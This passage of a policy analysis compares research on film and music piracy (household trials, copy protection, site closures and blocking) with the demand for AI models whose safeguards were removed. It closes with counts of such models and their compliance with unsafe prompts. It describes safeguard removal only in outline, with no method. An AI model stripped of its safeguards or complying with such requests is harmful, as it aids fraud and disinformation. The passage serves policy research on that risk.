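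The traffic figures cover everything a household did online, so they measure piracy only roughly. Uploads are a better measure than downloads, because BitTorrent users send pieces of files to each other, while most legal entertainment is only downloaded. BitTorrent accounted for 68% of identifiable uploads on the company's network, compared with 20% of downloads. If the entire fall in uploads came from BitTorrent, the households reduced their use of it by at most 7%.

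Of the households that received the gift, 65% watched it for at least an hour and a half at a stretch, so it did not fail for lack of interest. About three-quarters of all recipients also used BitTorrent, so at least 40% must have done both.

### Households whose tastes matched

To find out whether the package failed because it didn't suit these households, Godinho de Matos and colleagues measured fit with the kind of recommendation method that online shops use. They searched the BitTorrent logs from June to November 2014 for films that the same households tended to download. From each household's past downloads, they then predicted the 50, 100 or 150 films it would most like to see next. Fit is the share of those films that the package included.

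Average fit was only 10% to 12%, depending on the length of the list. Using the list of 50 films, the estimated effect of the gift on the chance that a household pirated, in percentage points, was

0.7 − 18.4 × fit,

where fit runs from 0 to 1. At zero fit the gift made no measurable difference. At the average fit of 12% it lowered the chance by about 1.5 points, and at a fit of 100% by about 18 points.

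This is the source of the experiment's best-known result, that households whose preferences matched the package were 18% less likely to use BitTorrent. The 18% is in percentage points, so from a starting level of about three-quarters, it would mean that roughly one pirating household in four stopped. The result is an extrapolation, because hardly any household had a fit near 100%, and on the list of 150 films none had more than 54%. The paper also reports that uploads fell by 45% at full fit, but that figure is on a logarithmic scale and converts to a fall of about 37%.

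Many of the households included in these estimates never watched the package, and 19% of those without the gift watched it anyway, some after subscribing on their own. In an appendix, Godinho de Matos and colleagues estimate that, at full fit, the gift lowered the chance of using BitTorrent by more than 33 points among households that watched because of it. That figure is the better estimate of how a well-matched service affects people who use it, while the 18 points better reflect the effect of offering one.

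The gift was assigned at random but fit was not, so households with a high fit may have differed in other ways that made them readier to switch. The researchers also used machine learning to predict which households would respond most. The most responsive fifth were moderate pirates, with 1.2 torrents a day before the experiment, and a larger share of their torrents were films. The two groups with the heaviest use, at almost four torrents a day, changed much less. Some of the apparent effect of fit may therefore be due to lower piracy before the experiment.

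Godinho de Matos and colleagues conclude that piracy has essentially no marginal cost for the vast majority of these households, because the response was small even at full fit. That conclusion is probably too strong. They measured fit only for films, since their logs did not identify individual episodes, so a household that found all its films in the package might have kept pirating series. When they counted only film piracy, the effect at full fit was between 15 and 23 points, depending on the list. They also counted a household as pirating if the firm saw it share a single title in six weeks, so a household that cut its piracy by 90% could look the same as one that changed nothing.

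Even if the conclusion is right about films, it may not carry over to AI, where each use of the alternative does have a drawback, because models without safeguards give poorer answers.

Having to wait for films also seems to have weakened the effect. The channels followed a broadcast schedule, so a film could be in the package but not yet available. Households that did not have to wait for suitable films became 3.2 points less likely to pirate, and each day of waiting reduced that drop by about 0.1 points. The average wait of six days therefore reduced it by about a fifth. These estimates are only weakly significant, but they fit Newell's point about late releases in Russia.

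### How good could a film catalogue get?

If pirates are more likely to switch when the legal catalogue fits their tastes, a bigger catalogue should help. Godinho de Matos and colleagues simulated a bigger catalogue, choosing first the films that their method recommended to the most households. A service would need 12,616 titles to include every film on every household's list of 150. Netflix's American catalogue had 5,601 titles in May 2016, and about a fifth of those were not films.

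Subscription catalogues also lacked the newer films pirates wanted, because studios usually released a film to these services 12 to 15 months after it opened in cinemas. Without films from the most recent 15 months, a catalogue of about 800 titles contained on average 24% of a household's top 15 recommendations, and one as large as Netflix's contained 50%. Each additional title helped less than the one before, because the most widely wanted films went in first.

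A general-purpose chatbot starts from a much better position than a legal film service, since it attempts nearly any harmless task and answers most of what most people ask. A studio could match what pirates offer by releasing films earlier and accepting the lost cinema revenue, but an AI company can close the gap with unsafeguarded models only where its chatbot refuses harmless requests.

### What pirates would pay

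Godinho de Matos and colleagues also used the experiment to estimate what pirates would pay for a legal service. They fitted a statistical model of how households choose between pay-per-view, subscription, piracy, any combination of these, and watching nothing. In the model, adding a dollar to an option's monthly price lowers its appeal by 0.166 units. For a household with full fit, the free package lowered the appeal of piracy by 1.081 units, the same effect as charging $6.50 a month for piracy (1.081 ÷ 0.166). The researchers took this as the value of a perfectly matched service to a pirate, then halved it to $3.25 because the simulation suggested that even Netflix's catalogue would reach a fit of only 50%. Netflix charged $7.99 to $8.99 at the time.

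The paper's figure for what pirates would pay, "at most" $3.25, is the central estimate for the best fit that the researchers thought a service could achieve, not a statistical upper limit. The coefficient of 1.081 has a large margin of error, so the 95% range for the price runs from slightly below zero to about $7. The households also faced only two prices, $0 with the gift and $13 without it, so the researchers had to use the model to estimate how households would respond to prices in between. They would have preferred to offer the package at several random prices, but the company ruled that out for business reasons.

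Some pirates pay much more than the average. Some of the households that weren't given the package subscribed on their own, at a normal price four times the estimate. In a survey by the research firm Kantar, people who infringed copyright said they spent £26.41 a quarter on digital media, compared with £16.18 for people who didn't, according to the advocacy blog Project DISCO. This is evidence against the idea that pirates as a group refuse to pay. It doesn't show that piracy makes people spend more, since people who love films and music probably do more of both.

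Willingness to pay also depends on who receives the money. In laboratory experiments on film piracy described in an LSE blog post, participants would pay significantly more for a legal copy when the money went to the Polish Film Institute, a public body that supports ambitious films, instead of the copyright holders. Some people who say a film is too expensive may really object to paying the copyright holders.

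Price still matters. Far more people watched the package when it was free (65%) than when it cost $13 (19%). But piracy stayed almost as common as before even when the package was free, so a price cut alone is unlikely to make many established pirates stop.

### Why the natural experiments found more

The natural experiments with film and television found that piracy of particular titles changed by roughly 6% to 20%, while the household experiment found no change in how many households pirated. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the natural experiments didn't measure the number of pirates.

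Godinho de Matos and colleagues also analysed their data by title. For each film or series in the package, they checked whether at least one household in each group had shared it before the gift, and whether at least one had done so during it. The chance of this fell by 3.6 percentage points in the group with the gift relative to the other group, from about 39%. This drop of around 9% is within the range of the natural experiments. The effect was larger for popular, highly rated and recent films.

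Some of the 9% may be a chance difference between the groups that disappeared, as such differences tend to do. Before the gift, the households that would receive it were sharing more of these titles than the others, 39% against 35%, but during the experiment both groups were at 35%. The title-level evidence agrees with the natural experiments but adds little to them.

The two kinds of study also observed different people. The firm monitored only the busiest exchanges, so the households it found were probably among the most active pirates. The natural experiments included everyone, from heavy users to people who pirated a single NBC comedy because iTunes no longer carried it. Casual pirates are probably more willing to switch to a legal service, and the household experiment left most of them out.

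Use of the package rose as soon as the company switched it on and dropped as soon as the company took it away, so households evidently needed no time to learn how it worked. But they might have needed longer than six weeks to stop checking pirate sites first, and a permanent service would have given them a reason to. A longer trial could also have shown less switching, if the novelty wore off.

BitTorrent use was a reasonable measure of piracy in early 2015, though it missed people who streamed from illegal sites. It would be a poor measure now. *The Impact of Video Piracy on Content Producers and Distributors* (Nolan, Williams and Zhang, 2022) tracks 10,337 North American households in 2017 and 2018, when cheap streaming boxes set up for piracy were spreading. About 9.5% of the households began using the software these boxes ran on, and an industry report found that over two-thirds of households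 with such devices had them configured for pirated material. The adopters then used legal subscription services more than similar households did, by the equivalent of up to half an hour of high-definition video a day. Nolan and colleagues think the boxes also made legal services easier to reach. Piracy and legal viewing grew together in these homes, as they had coexisted in the homes with the free package.

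The film industry has an interest in the conclusion that free legal access is not enough, because it supports the case for enforcement. Part of the experiment's funding came from a Carnegie Mellon University research centre that receives unrestricted gifts from the Motion Picture Association of America. Godinho de Matos and colleagues say they worked without oversight or editorial control. One of them, Michael Smith, also co-wrote the studies of NBC and Hulu, which are among the best evidence that legal access reduces piracy. The funding matters more for how they present the results than for the results themselves. They emphasise that piracy must become harder or riskier before legal services can draw people away from it, but the experiment didn't test this, because it made piracy no harder or riskier.

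For AI, the household measure is closer to the proposal's claim that people will stop using models without safeguards. The title measure corresponds to a weaker claim, that they will use those models less for tasks a safeguarded service also performs. The experiment gives some support to the weaker claim and very little to the stronger one, at least for people who already have the alternative set up.

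### Does copy protection drive people to piracy?

Legal services can also lose customers by adding restrictions to their own products. Until 2007 the major record companies sold downloads with copy protection, or digital rights management (DRM). It was meant to stop buyers from sharing songs, but it also made it harder to back them up or move them between computers, and songs from one company's shop often wouldn't play on another company's device. Pirated copies had none of these problems. Dinah Vernik of Rice University and her co-authors built a theoretical model around this difference. They wrote, in a passage quoted in TorrentFreak's *Eureka! Ditching DRM Decreases Piracy*, that "only the legal users pay the price and suffer from the restrictions."

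In their model, removing the protection can reduce piracy by making legal downloads more convenient and by lowering prices. Prices fall because downloads become as flexible as CDs, so the two formats compete harder. The idea is therefore coherent, but we can't tell from a model how many pirates would switch.

In *Don't Think Twice, It's All Right*, Sinha, Machado and Sellman (2010) surveyed students at a large public university, 816 in the spring of 2007 and 1,312 in the autumn of 2008, to estimate what they would pay for music with and without copy protection. Students saw the protection as a defect and would pay more for music without it. According to the estimates, removing it would turn some "hardcore pirates" into customers, and record companies could gain further by lowering their prices. But Sinha and colleagues did not observe anyone giving up piracy, and the students, whose average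 age was 19.7 in the first survey, are not typical music buyers.

Better evidence on actual behaviour comes from EMI, which in April 2007 unexpectedly became the first major record company to drop copy protection from its whole catalogue. The other three majors did not fully follow until April 2009. Zhang (2014), in *Intellectual Property Strategy and the Long Tail*, used the two years in between for a difference-in-differences comparison of 5,864 albums by 634 artists. Removing the protection raised EMI's digital sales by about 10%, which matches the company's own impression. Albums that had sold fewer than 25,000 copies in their first three years gained 30%, while bestsellers showed no clear change.

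Zhang attributes the gain to sharing, so it may not show that restrictions drive customers away. Once people could share songs freely with friends, they discovered artists they hadn't known, and some then bought more. She argues that if buyers had simply been paying for a better product, sales of bestsellers should have risen too. She also looked at artists who had recorded for both EMI and a rival. When EMI removed its protection, these artists' lesser-known albums at the rival also sold more, although those albums were no easier to use than before.

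The second test is convincing evidence that discovery played a part. The first is less convincing because her estimate for the top sellers is very imprecise, ranging from a fall of about a third to a rise of nearly a quarter. Convenience may have helped the top sellers a little.

Zhang's data cover sales, not piracy, and she acknowledges that piracy could even have risen. Few of the new sales seem to have come from former pirates. Sales of jazz and classical music, which people pirated least, rose 28%, while hip hop and R&B, which they pirated most, showed no significant gain. If many pirates had switched to buying, the most pirated genres should have gained more than the least pirated. The EMI case therefore shows that a company can relax its restrictions without losing money, but it is not evidence that doing so shrinks the illicit market.

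Copy protection is still the closest parallel to over-refusal in piracy. In both cases a company restricts everyone because it can't tell legitimate users from the rest. Copying a song to a second computer looks the same to the software whether the computer belongs to the buyer or to a stranger, and a question about a software vulnerability can read the same whether it comes from a defender or an attacker. The restriction hurts people who stay with the legal product, while anyone willing to use the alternative avoids it.

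A refusal disrupts a single use more than copy protection did, because a protected song still played and most buyers could ignore the protection until they changed devices. But many people rarely see a refusal, whereas every song came with copy protection. Over-refusal should therefore matter little to most users and a great deal to a few, such as security researchers, whose ordinary work resembles what the safeguards are meant to stop. The 10% gain at EMI can't be used to estimate the effect of reducing over-refusal, because much of that gain seems to have come from friends sharing songs, and a chatbot's answers don't spread in the same way.

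The parallel is weakest on what a company loses by loosening its restrictions. EMI's former head of digital operations, Barney Wragg, told Zhang that no form of copy protection had ever stopped flagrant piracy. EMI's songs were already on file-sharing networks, so it could drop the protection and lose little. An AI company's safeguards do stop some harmful uses of its own model, which is often more capable than any model without safeguards. The company can loosen its restrictions as EMI did only where it refuses requests by mistake, and it has to find those mistakes without also allowing requests it was right to refuse.

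## What did enforcement against piracy achieve?

Enforcement often reduced piracy, but some of the clearest effects faded within months, and people who lost a pirate site did not always move to a legal one. The household experiment had left open whether pirates would switch if piracy became harder or riskier. Governments and courts have tried to make it both by threatening users with penalties, closing pirate sites and ordering internet providers to block them. Researchers call a sudden legal action of this kind an enforcement shock when they can measure its effect.

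In the film-viewer model, the threat of a penalty raises c, the burden of pirating each title, as long as people believe it. Closing or blocking a site mainly raises F, the one-time effort of learning how to pirate, because anyone who finds a replacement can carry on as before. We therefore expect threats to work until people see that nobody gets caught, and closures until people find another site.

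### Penalties for users

Swedish internet traffic fell by 40% on 1 April 2009, the day a law known as IPRED made it easier to catch people who shared files illegally. The law let copyright holders ask a court to make an internet provider reveal which customer was behind an IP address. The court would agree only if the customer had uploaded copyrighted files or downloaded a great many. But BitTorrent users upload while they download, so most file sharers were at risk.

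*Piracy and music sales* (Adermon and Liang, 2014) estimated the effects of Sweden's anti-piracy reform by comparing Sweden with Norway and Finland, where the law had not changed. Over the first six months, the reform reduced internet traffic by 16% and raised music sales by 36%. Both effects then almost disappeared.

Piracy itself must have fallen by more than 16%, because much internet traffic isn't piracy. In an earlier version of the study, *Piracy, Music and Movies*, Adermon and Liang (2010) estimated that traffic fell by 18%. They assumed that file sharing made up half of all traffic, roughly its share in Germany, which would mean that piracy fell by about 37%.

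The earlier version also shows how the effect faded. Traffic was 22.5% lower than expected in the first three months, 14.3% lower in the next three and only 1.5% lower by the end of the year. The boost to sales of CDs and other physical music shrank over the same period, from 31% to 23% to 9%.

Adermon and Liang think weak enforcement was the likely reason, and file sharers had reason to stop worrying. By October 2010 the courts had convicted nobody under the law, and copyright holders had not obtained a single name because every case had gone to appeal. Within weeks of the law taking effect, several internet providers had announced that they would destroy the records linking customers to IP addresses. Some of the initial fear may also have come from the trial of four operators of The Pirate Bay, then the largest BitTorrent site, which began in February 2009 and ended in guilty verdicts that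 April.

American file sharers seem to have reacted to threats in the same way. Adermon and Liang write that piracy fell in 2003 after the record industry announced that it would sue users, then rose again when the industry indicated that only major offenders risked being sued.

A French law passed in May 2009 created an agency, HADOPI, to warn internet users suspected of piracy, first by email and then by registered post. After a third offence within a year, a judge could suspend the person's internet account for up to a month. Danaher, Smith and colleagues (2014), in *The Effect of Graduated Response Anti-Piracy Laws on Music Sales*, compared the four major record companies' iTunes sales in France with their sales in Britain, Italy, Spain, Germany and Belgium. For just over two years from the end of March 2009, French sales were 22% to 25% higher than expected from the trend in the other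 countries.

Sales began to pull ahead in March 2009, when Parliament was still debating the law and French Google searches for "HADOPI" jumped. The law took effect in October, the agency sent its first warnings in September 2010, and nobody had been penalized by the time the data ended in May 2011. If the law caused the increase, its effect at first came entirely from people hearing about it.

The early start could also mean that something else raised French sales that spring. To check, Danaher and colleagues compared genres. Sales rose by 30% for rap and hip hop, which the French pirated most, 17% for rock and pop, and 7% for rarely pirated genres such as classical and jazz. We would expect that order if former pirates were now buying music, but the margins of error are too wide to be sure that the genres differed at all. TorrentFreak (2012) objected that French sales had been growing faster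 before March 2009 than afterwards. That doesn't refute the result, because sales in the other five countries had followed much the same path until then, and the estimate comes from the gap that later opened between France and those countries.

The gap may have narrowed towards the end, but the data were inconclusive. TorrentFreak's *French Anti-Piracy Law Decreased Music Consumption Variety, Research Suggests* (2019) covers work by Ruben Savelkoul of KU Leuven, who also found that the law raised digital sales. According to Techdirt, this effect shrank over time for all but the bigger artists.

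The French gain was modest, at €13.8 million a year by Danaher and colleagues' estimate. Artists and record companies would receive about 70% of that, or €9.7 million, while the agency cost about €12 million a year to run. Danaher and colleagues warn that this comparison leaves out films and every music shop except iTunes, at a time when digital sales were only about a fifth of the French music market. The record companies supplied the data, and IFPI, the international record industry body, paid Danaher to present the results and write a non-technical version of the paper.

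### Closing a single supplier

On 19 January 2012 the US Department of Justice shut down Megaupload, a site where people stored files and shared links to them. It held 25 million gigabytes of data, much of it pirated film, and at one point accounted for 4% of the world's internet traffic. *Gone in 60 Seconds* (Danaher and Smith, 2014) examined legal film downloads and rentals in 12 countries after the shutdown. In December 2011, 17% of internet users in Spain visited Megaupload or its streaming site, compared with under 2% in the US. If the shutdown led people who pirated films to pay for them, legal downloads and rentals should have risen most in countries like Spain.

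After Megaupload closed, digital film sales were 2.5% to 3.3% higher for each additional percentage point of a country's population that had used the site. Over the following 18 weeks, the closure raised three film studios' digital revenue by an estimated 6.5% to 8.5%. The same weeks a year later showed no such pattern, so the rise was probably not seasonal. The result depends heavily on Spain, France, Belgium and Mexico, the four countries where Megaupload was most popular. The studios provided the data but, according to Danaher and Smith, had no control over the findings.

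Few of Megaupload's users became regular customers. The closure brought the three studios between 54,000 and 66,000 extra purchases and rentals a week. About 24 million people in those countries had visited the sites in December, so this was roughly one extra transaction a week for every 400 visitors. Other studios presumably gained as well, but the increase would have to be many times larger to suggest that most users had switched.

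Cinemas saw no general gain from the closure of Megaupload. *Piracy and Box Office Movie Revenues* (Peukert, Claussen and Kretschmer, 2017) used weekend takings for 308 films in 14 countries to compare films that had been available through Megaupload with films that had not. On average, the affected films did worse after the closure, though the estimate is imprecise. But by the paper's most cautious estimates, the widest releases gained 47% relative to mid-sized ones, and the narrowest lost 4%.

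Peukert and colleagues suggest that small films rely on word of mouth, some of it from pirates, while blockbusters can rely on advertising. That would explain why the closure affected the two groups differently. However, only 5.5% of the study's observations date from after the closure, so the size of either effect is very uncertain.

Seven months earlier, German police had seized a different kind of site, kino.to, which listed links to pirated films and programmes and received 79% of German visits to pirate streaming sites. *Catch Me if You Can* (Aguiar, Claussen and Peukert, 2018) tracked the web browsing of 5,000 people in Germany and 5,000 each in France, Italy and Britain throughout 2011. After the closure on 8 June, people who had used kino.to made 27% fewer visits to pirate sites. The fall would have been far larger if they had not found substitutes. Across all the Germans in the sample,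 visits to pirate sites fell by only 4.5%.

Piracy began to recover after about five weeks and was almost back to its earlier level by the end of the year. Visits to legal film sites did not rise significantly overall, but visits to cinema websites rose by 2.6% among people who had used kino.to and no other pirate site. These people were less likely to know of an alternative, which may explain the increase. Visits to cinema websites also rose among people who read news about the closure, whether or not they had used kino.to.

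Closing Megaupload raised sales, but closing kino.to achieved little. Danaher, Hersh and colleagues (2020) point out in *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* that Megaupload stored the pirated files, so closing it also broke the links on many other sites. Kino.to mostly linked to files on other companies' servers, which stayed online, so a competitor could offer the same films by listing the same links. They also cite research by Reimers in which legal e-book sales rose after a company had pirated copies taken down.

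After Megaupload closed, fear of prosecution also led several rival file hosts to stop people from sharing files with strangers, so the closure removed more than one supplier. In Germany, new suppliers appeared instead. Over the following six months, visits were split about equally among the site that had ranked second, a newly opened site and a group of 17 smaller ones. Aguiar and colleagues expect such a fragmented market to be harder to shut down.

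These closures also affected existing pirates, who wanted new films every week and needed somewhere to get them. But someone who has downloaded an AI model can keep using it after its source is gone, so closing the source would mainly affect newcomers.

News about the kino.to closure may have drawn new people to piracy. Germans who had never used the site but read an article about its closure increased their visits to other pirate sites by about 35%. Most of the increase came from readers of articles that named alternatives or suggested that viewers of pirated streams faced no legal consequences. Only 100 people in the sample fell into this group, and they chose to read the articles, so some were perhaps already curious about piracy. Still, almost half of the articles that people in the sample read mentioned alternative sites. A well-publicised crackdown on AI models without safeguards could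 advertise those models in the same way.

### Blocking one site, then many

A court can also order internet providers to block a pirate site, which leaves the site and its files online but makes them harder to reach. Britain is an especially useful case because it did this on three different scales. Providers serving 98% of the market blocked The Pirate Bay in 2012, 19 more sites in November 2013 and another 53 in November 2014.

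The blocks applied to nearly everyone at once, so there was no unaffected group for comparison. Danaher and colleagues instead compared people who had often used the blocked sites with people who had used them rarely or never. Heavy users had much more to lose from a block, so any effect should show up as a larger change in their behaviour.

Blocking The Pirate Bay alone did not increase the use of legal sites. Its users went to other pirate sites or to virtual private network (VPN) services, which let people get around a block by appearing to be in another country. But after the blocks of 2013 and 2014, piracy fell and the affected users made 7% to 12% more visits to legal subscription sites. The 2014 blocks also led some people to buy new subscriptions.

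Danaher and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of sites blocked. Someone who loses one site probably knows another, but after losing twenty they may have to find an unfamiliar site, learn how it works and risk downloading malware. A legal service may then be less trouble. A large round of blocks may also convince people that the authorities are serious about piracy in general. The researchers found evidence for the first explanation, the extra effort of searching and learning.

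An earlier analysis of the 2014 blocks used a panel of 58,809 people and found that visits to the blocked sites fell by 90%, with no increase at sites that remained open, according to ISPreview. Smith's *Website Blocking Revisited* reports that total piracy fell by 22% among people who had used the blocked sites and by 16% among all users. Visits to paid streaming sites rose by 6%, and viewing on free, advert-funded ones rose by 10%. The figure for paid sites was statistically weak, with a confidence level of only 75%, according to TorrentFreak's *Pirate Site Blocking Boosts Interest in VPNs, Research Shows* (2020).

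The 6% was also smaller than the 12% that Danaher, Smith and Telang reported for the blocks of 2013, even though the later blocks covered nearly three times as many sites. Smith suggests that the people still pirating by then were more scattered across sites or less willing to pay. The panel data end three months after the blocks, so they can't show whether these people later found new sites, as the Germans did.

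Other things changed between 2012 and 2014 besides the number of blocked sites. Each round of blocks added to the previous ones, and legal streaming was improving. Netflix had opened in Britain only in January 2012, a few months before providers blocked The Pirate Bay, so pirates had a less established service to switch to than they did two years later. These changes complicate comparisons between rounds, but not comparisons between users within the same round.

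The British studies came from the research centre that helped to fund the household experiment. *Website Blocking Revisited* (Danaher, Smith and Telang, 2016) acknowledges that the centre received gifts from the film industry. However, the researchers also reported that blocking The Pirate Bay alone had failed, a finding the industry was unlikely to welcome.

Evidence from the Netherlands also suggests that blocking a single site does little to reduce piracy. Joost Poort and co-authors found no effect on total piracy from the Dutch block of The Pirate Bay, according to Danaher and colleagues' review. In Italy, the number of pirates has fallen recently, which the anti-piracy body FAPAV credits to a new law and site blocking. That fall is much weaker evidence than the British studies, because FAPAV's surveys follow one country over time and can't separate the effect of blocking from other changes.

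### Less piracy, more legal use or more revenue?

An enforcement action can achieve one of these outcomes without the others, though people often treat them as the same. The table shows what researchers found on each.

| Action | Piracy | Legal use | Revenue | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish law, 2009 | Internet traffic down 16% for six months | More music bought | Music sales up 36% for six months | Adermon and Liang |
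| French warnings, 2009 | Not estimated | iTunes sales up 22% to 25% | About €13.8 million a year | Danaher and colleagues |
| Closure of kino.to, 2011 | Down 4.5% overall, 27% among its users | No significant rise | Not estimated | Aguiar and colleagues |
| Closure of Megaupload, 2012 | Not estimated | Film purchases up 7% to 9%, rentals up 6% to 8% | Digital film revenue up 6.5% to 8.5% | Danaher and Smith |
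| UK block of one site, 2012 | Users moved to other pirate sites | No rise | Not estimated | Danaher and colleagues |
| UK block of 19 sites, 2013 | Fell | Subscription site visits up 12% | Not estimated | Danaher and colleagues |
| UK block of 53 sites, 2014 | Down 22% among affected users | Subscription site visits up 6% | Not estimated | Smith |

Only the Swedish study estimated both piracy and revenue. The French and Megaupload studies found higher sales, from which it is reasonable to infer that some pirates switched to legal sources, particularly for Megaupload, where sales rose most in the countries that had used it most. But higher sales don't show how much piracy remained. The British studies estimated piracy but not revenue, and an extra visit to Netflix brings in no money if the visitor already subscribes.

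Music sales also responded more to enforcement than cinema takings did. The Swedish law had no significant effect on cinema tickets or DVDs in its first six months, although Adermon and Liang could not rule out a small one. Aguiar and colleagues cite research that found no lasting effect of stricter laws on box office revenue in six countries, including France and the United States. Going to the cinema is also an evening out, so it is a poorer substitute for a pirated copy than a legal download is.

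If people replaced every hour of pirated viewing with an hour of legal viewing, legal viewing would rise as much as piracy fell. *Do Pirated Video Streams Crowd Out Non-Pirated Video Streams?* (Oh, Wallsten and Lovin, 2020) estimated that pirated viewing displaced legal viewing almost one for one in American homes in 2016 and 2017. But when former users of kino.to pirated less, they replaced almost none of that viewing with legal viewing. They may have watched less, or done something else online.

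The film industry gains nothing when someone stops pirating films but doesn't buy them. Aguiar and colleagues therefore conclude that closing kino.to probably left society worse off, because viewers lost access to films and sellers earned no more. For AI safety, however, it helps when someone stops using a model without safeguards, even if they don't subscribe to a safeguarded service, because they can no longer use that model to do harm. The figures on piracy therefore matter more here than those on revenue, and by that measure closing kino.to was a small and temporary success.

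The comparison also slightly overstates the effect of enforcement, because the least committed pirates probably stop first. The British researchers raise the possibility that the pirates who remained in 2014 were harder to convert. A 22% fall in piracy overall could therefore include a smaller fall among the most determined pirates, and the most determined users matter most for AI.

### Does enforcement work better with a good legal alternative?

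There are good theoretical reasons to think so. In the film-viewer model, people choose whichever source costs them least per title. Suppose, using invented numbers, that piracy costs a viewer the equivalent of $1 per title, a legal subscription with a poor catalogue causes disappointment equivalent to $5, and pay-per-view costs more than either. The viewer then pirates everything.

If enforcement raises the cost of piracy to $3, the viewer still pirates, because $3 is less than $5. If the legal catalogue improves instead, so that the disappointment falls to $2, the viewer still pirates, because $2 is more than $1. If both happen, the legal service costs $2 and piracy costs $3, so the viewer switches completely. Real viewers differ, and some would respond to either change alone, but both changes together could still reduce piracy by more than the sum of their separate effects.

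To test this directly, a researcher would need four similar groups: one with stronger enforcement, one with a better legal service, one with both and one with neither. The extra benefit of combining them would be

fall in piracy with both − fall with enforcement alone − fall with the better service alone,

where each fall is relative to the group with neither. None of the studies described here had all four groups. Godinho de Matos and colleagues changed only the legal offer, and the enforcement studies changed only the risk or difficulty of piracy. The Megaupload study could not test the combination either, because it covered only countries where people could already buy films online.

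Sweden provides the best indirect evidence. In June 2009, two months after the law took effect, a market research firm asked 429 file sharers whether it had changed their behaviour. Of these, 23% said they had stopped using file-sharing sites and 37% said they used them less. Among those who had stopped or cut back, 49% said they used free, legal streaming services funded by adverts instead. Another 17% said they bought more music than before, 9% said they had started buying it, and only 2% said they paid for a subscription without adverts.

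A year later, the firm asked people who were sharing fewer files than the year before to give their reasons, and let them choose more than one. Of these people, 56% cited Spotify, 34% the law, and 25% better legal services in general. Meanwhile, the share of Swedes aged 15 to 74 who used Spotify's free version had risen from 23% to 42%.

Sales figures fit this account. The law's effect on physical music sales faded as file sharers lost their fear, but digital music sales kept growing. They were 83% higher than expected in the third quarter of 2009 and about twice the expected level in the fourth, when internet traffic had recovered. Adermon and Liang think the law pushed people towards streaming and habit kept some of them there. They also suggest the sudden demand may have led streaming services to expand. Spotify's free version was invitation-only at the time, so not everyone could join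 at once.

The digital estimate is the least reliable part of the study because it uses only 36 observations, one per quarter for each of three countries. Digital music was also a small market in 2009, worth 140 million kronor compared with 719 million for physical music, so a large percentage increase added relatively little money. Spotify, a Swedish company, might also have grown faster in Sweden than in Norway or Finland even without the new law.

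The streaming boom also makes it harder to tell how far piracy recovered. Adermon and Liang note that streaming produces internet traffic too, so some of the increase in Swedish traffic at the end of 2009 may have come from former pirates listening legally. If much of it did, the law's effect on piracy lasted longer than the traffic figures suggest.

The kino.to case fits the same idea, because Europeans could not yet subscribe to a flat-rate service like Netflix in 2011. Aguiar and colleagues speculate that more pirates would have switched if legal films had been cheaper and more widely available. Netflix was available in Britain in 2013 and 2014, and some pirates did switch. But the British blocks also covered many more sites, and when providers had earlier blocked only one, Netflix's availability was not enough to make pirates switch. We therefore can't tell how much of the difference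 was due to the legal alternative and how much to the number of sites blocked.

Quintais and Poort (2019), in *The Decline of Online Piracy*, argue that copyright infringement falls because of markets rather than enforcement. The Swedish data give this some support, since digital music kept growing after the fear of being caught had faded. But the most abrupt change in the data was the fall in traffic on the day the law came into force. Spotify was already available by then, so a better market can't explain the fall.

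If the Swedish pattern is typical, it matters whether a legal alternative is available when enforcement begins. The fear lasted about six months, and in that time people who had stopped sharing files could try a free legal service that many of them liked. If the law had come two years before Spotify, most of its effect would probably have worn off by the time there was anything to switch to.

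## Who uses AI models without safeguards, and for what?

Nobody has counted the people who use AI models without safeguards, but researchers have counted models, downloads and applications. Those counts suggest that much of the demand is for general chat and sexual role-play, and less is for security work or crime. This use is harder to measure than piracy was. Monitoring firms could log file sharers online, but a model on someone's own computer can run offline, leaving no online activity to log.

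### How many models are there?

10a Labs published the most recent detailed count in *Uncensored Open-weight Models*. It searched the largest model-hosting site for models published between January 2024 and early March 2026, and found 3,471 original models that someone had altered not to refuse requests, along with 8,164 compressed copies, an average of 2.4 per original. Compression shrinks a model so that it runs on an ordinary computer, usually with some loss of quality. Different people usually alter the models and compress them, and three accounts made 52% of the copies. Because the copies are spread across so many accounts, a model usually stays available after its original disappears.

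Other researchers got higher numbers by counting different things. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) traced which models derive from which and found 11,598 that lack proper safeguards. About three-quarters of these are compressed copies. The total also includes models whose developers never gave them effective safeguards. Seven of the ten most downloaded models on the list are original releases of this kind, and they account for about 40% of the list's downloads.

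*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) found 8,608 repositories, the pages from which people download a model, by searching for labels such as "uncensored". "Roleplay" was also a search term, so some of these may be ordinary models tuned for games. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported on the news site Transformer that over 6,500 models had tags indicating that their safeguards had been removed.

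| Count | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 3,471 | Original altered models, January 2024 to March 2026 | *Uncensored Open-weight Models* |
| 8,164 | Compressed copies of altered models, same period | *Uncensored Open-weight Models* |
| 8,608 | Repositories with labels such as "uncensored" or "roleplay", to September 2025 | Sokhansanj |
| 11,598 | Models without proper safeguards, altered or not, including copies | Lin and colleagues |
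| Over 6,500 | Models tagged as altered, July 2026 | Stokel-Walker |

Counts of models altered to remove safeguards measure supply, which can grow without any change in demand. The number altered by one popular method rose from about 600 in 2024 to over 6,000 by May 2026, according to Michigan Public. Much of that growth came after November 2025, when a new tool automated the work. 10a Labs counted about 89 original altered models published per month before then and about 338 per month afterwards. Among people who had published any, 61% had published only one.

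### Do these models answer everything?

Sokhansanj gave 50 unsafe prompts, including requests for election disinformation and criminal instructions, to 20 altered models and five unaltered ones. The altered models complied at least partly with 80.0% of the prompts on average, and the unaltered ones with 19.2%. For harmful instructions, such as how to run a fraud, compliance was almost zero among unaltered models and more than 75% among altered ones. Smaller models were sometimes as compliant as models five times their size.

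The comparison group had only five models, and one of them complied with 39% of the prompts. The other four averaged about 14%, so removing safeguards may make more difference than the headline figures suggest. Lin and colleagues found a similar gap with different prompts, 69% against 23%. Both studies measured whether a model attempted to help, not whether its help was useful.

Someone who switches models to avoid refusals will therefore still get a few, at least for requests this extreme. The earlier worked example assumed that the model without safeguards never refuses, which makes that model look slightly more attractive than it is.

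### What do people build with them?

Applications are better evidence of use than models, because a developer has to decide what an application is for. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on a public code-sharing site that use, recommend or default to an altered model. General chatbots made up 37%, security tools 16% and document-processing tools another 16%. Only 92, under 6%, were for sexual role-play or stories. Most are probably small personal projects, since they average about seven "stars" (the site's version of a bookmark) each.

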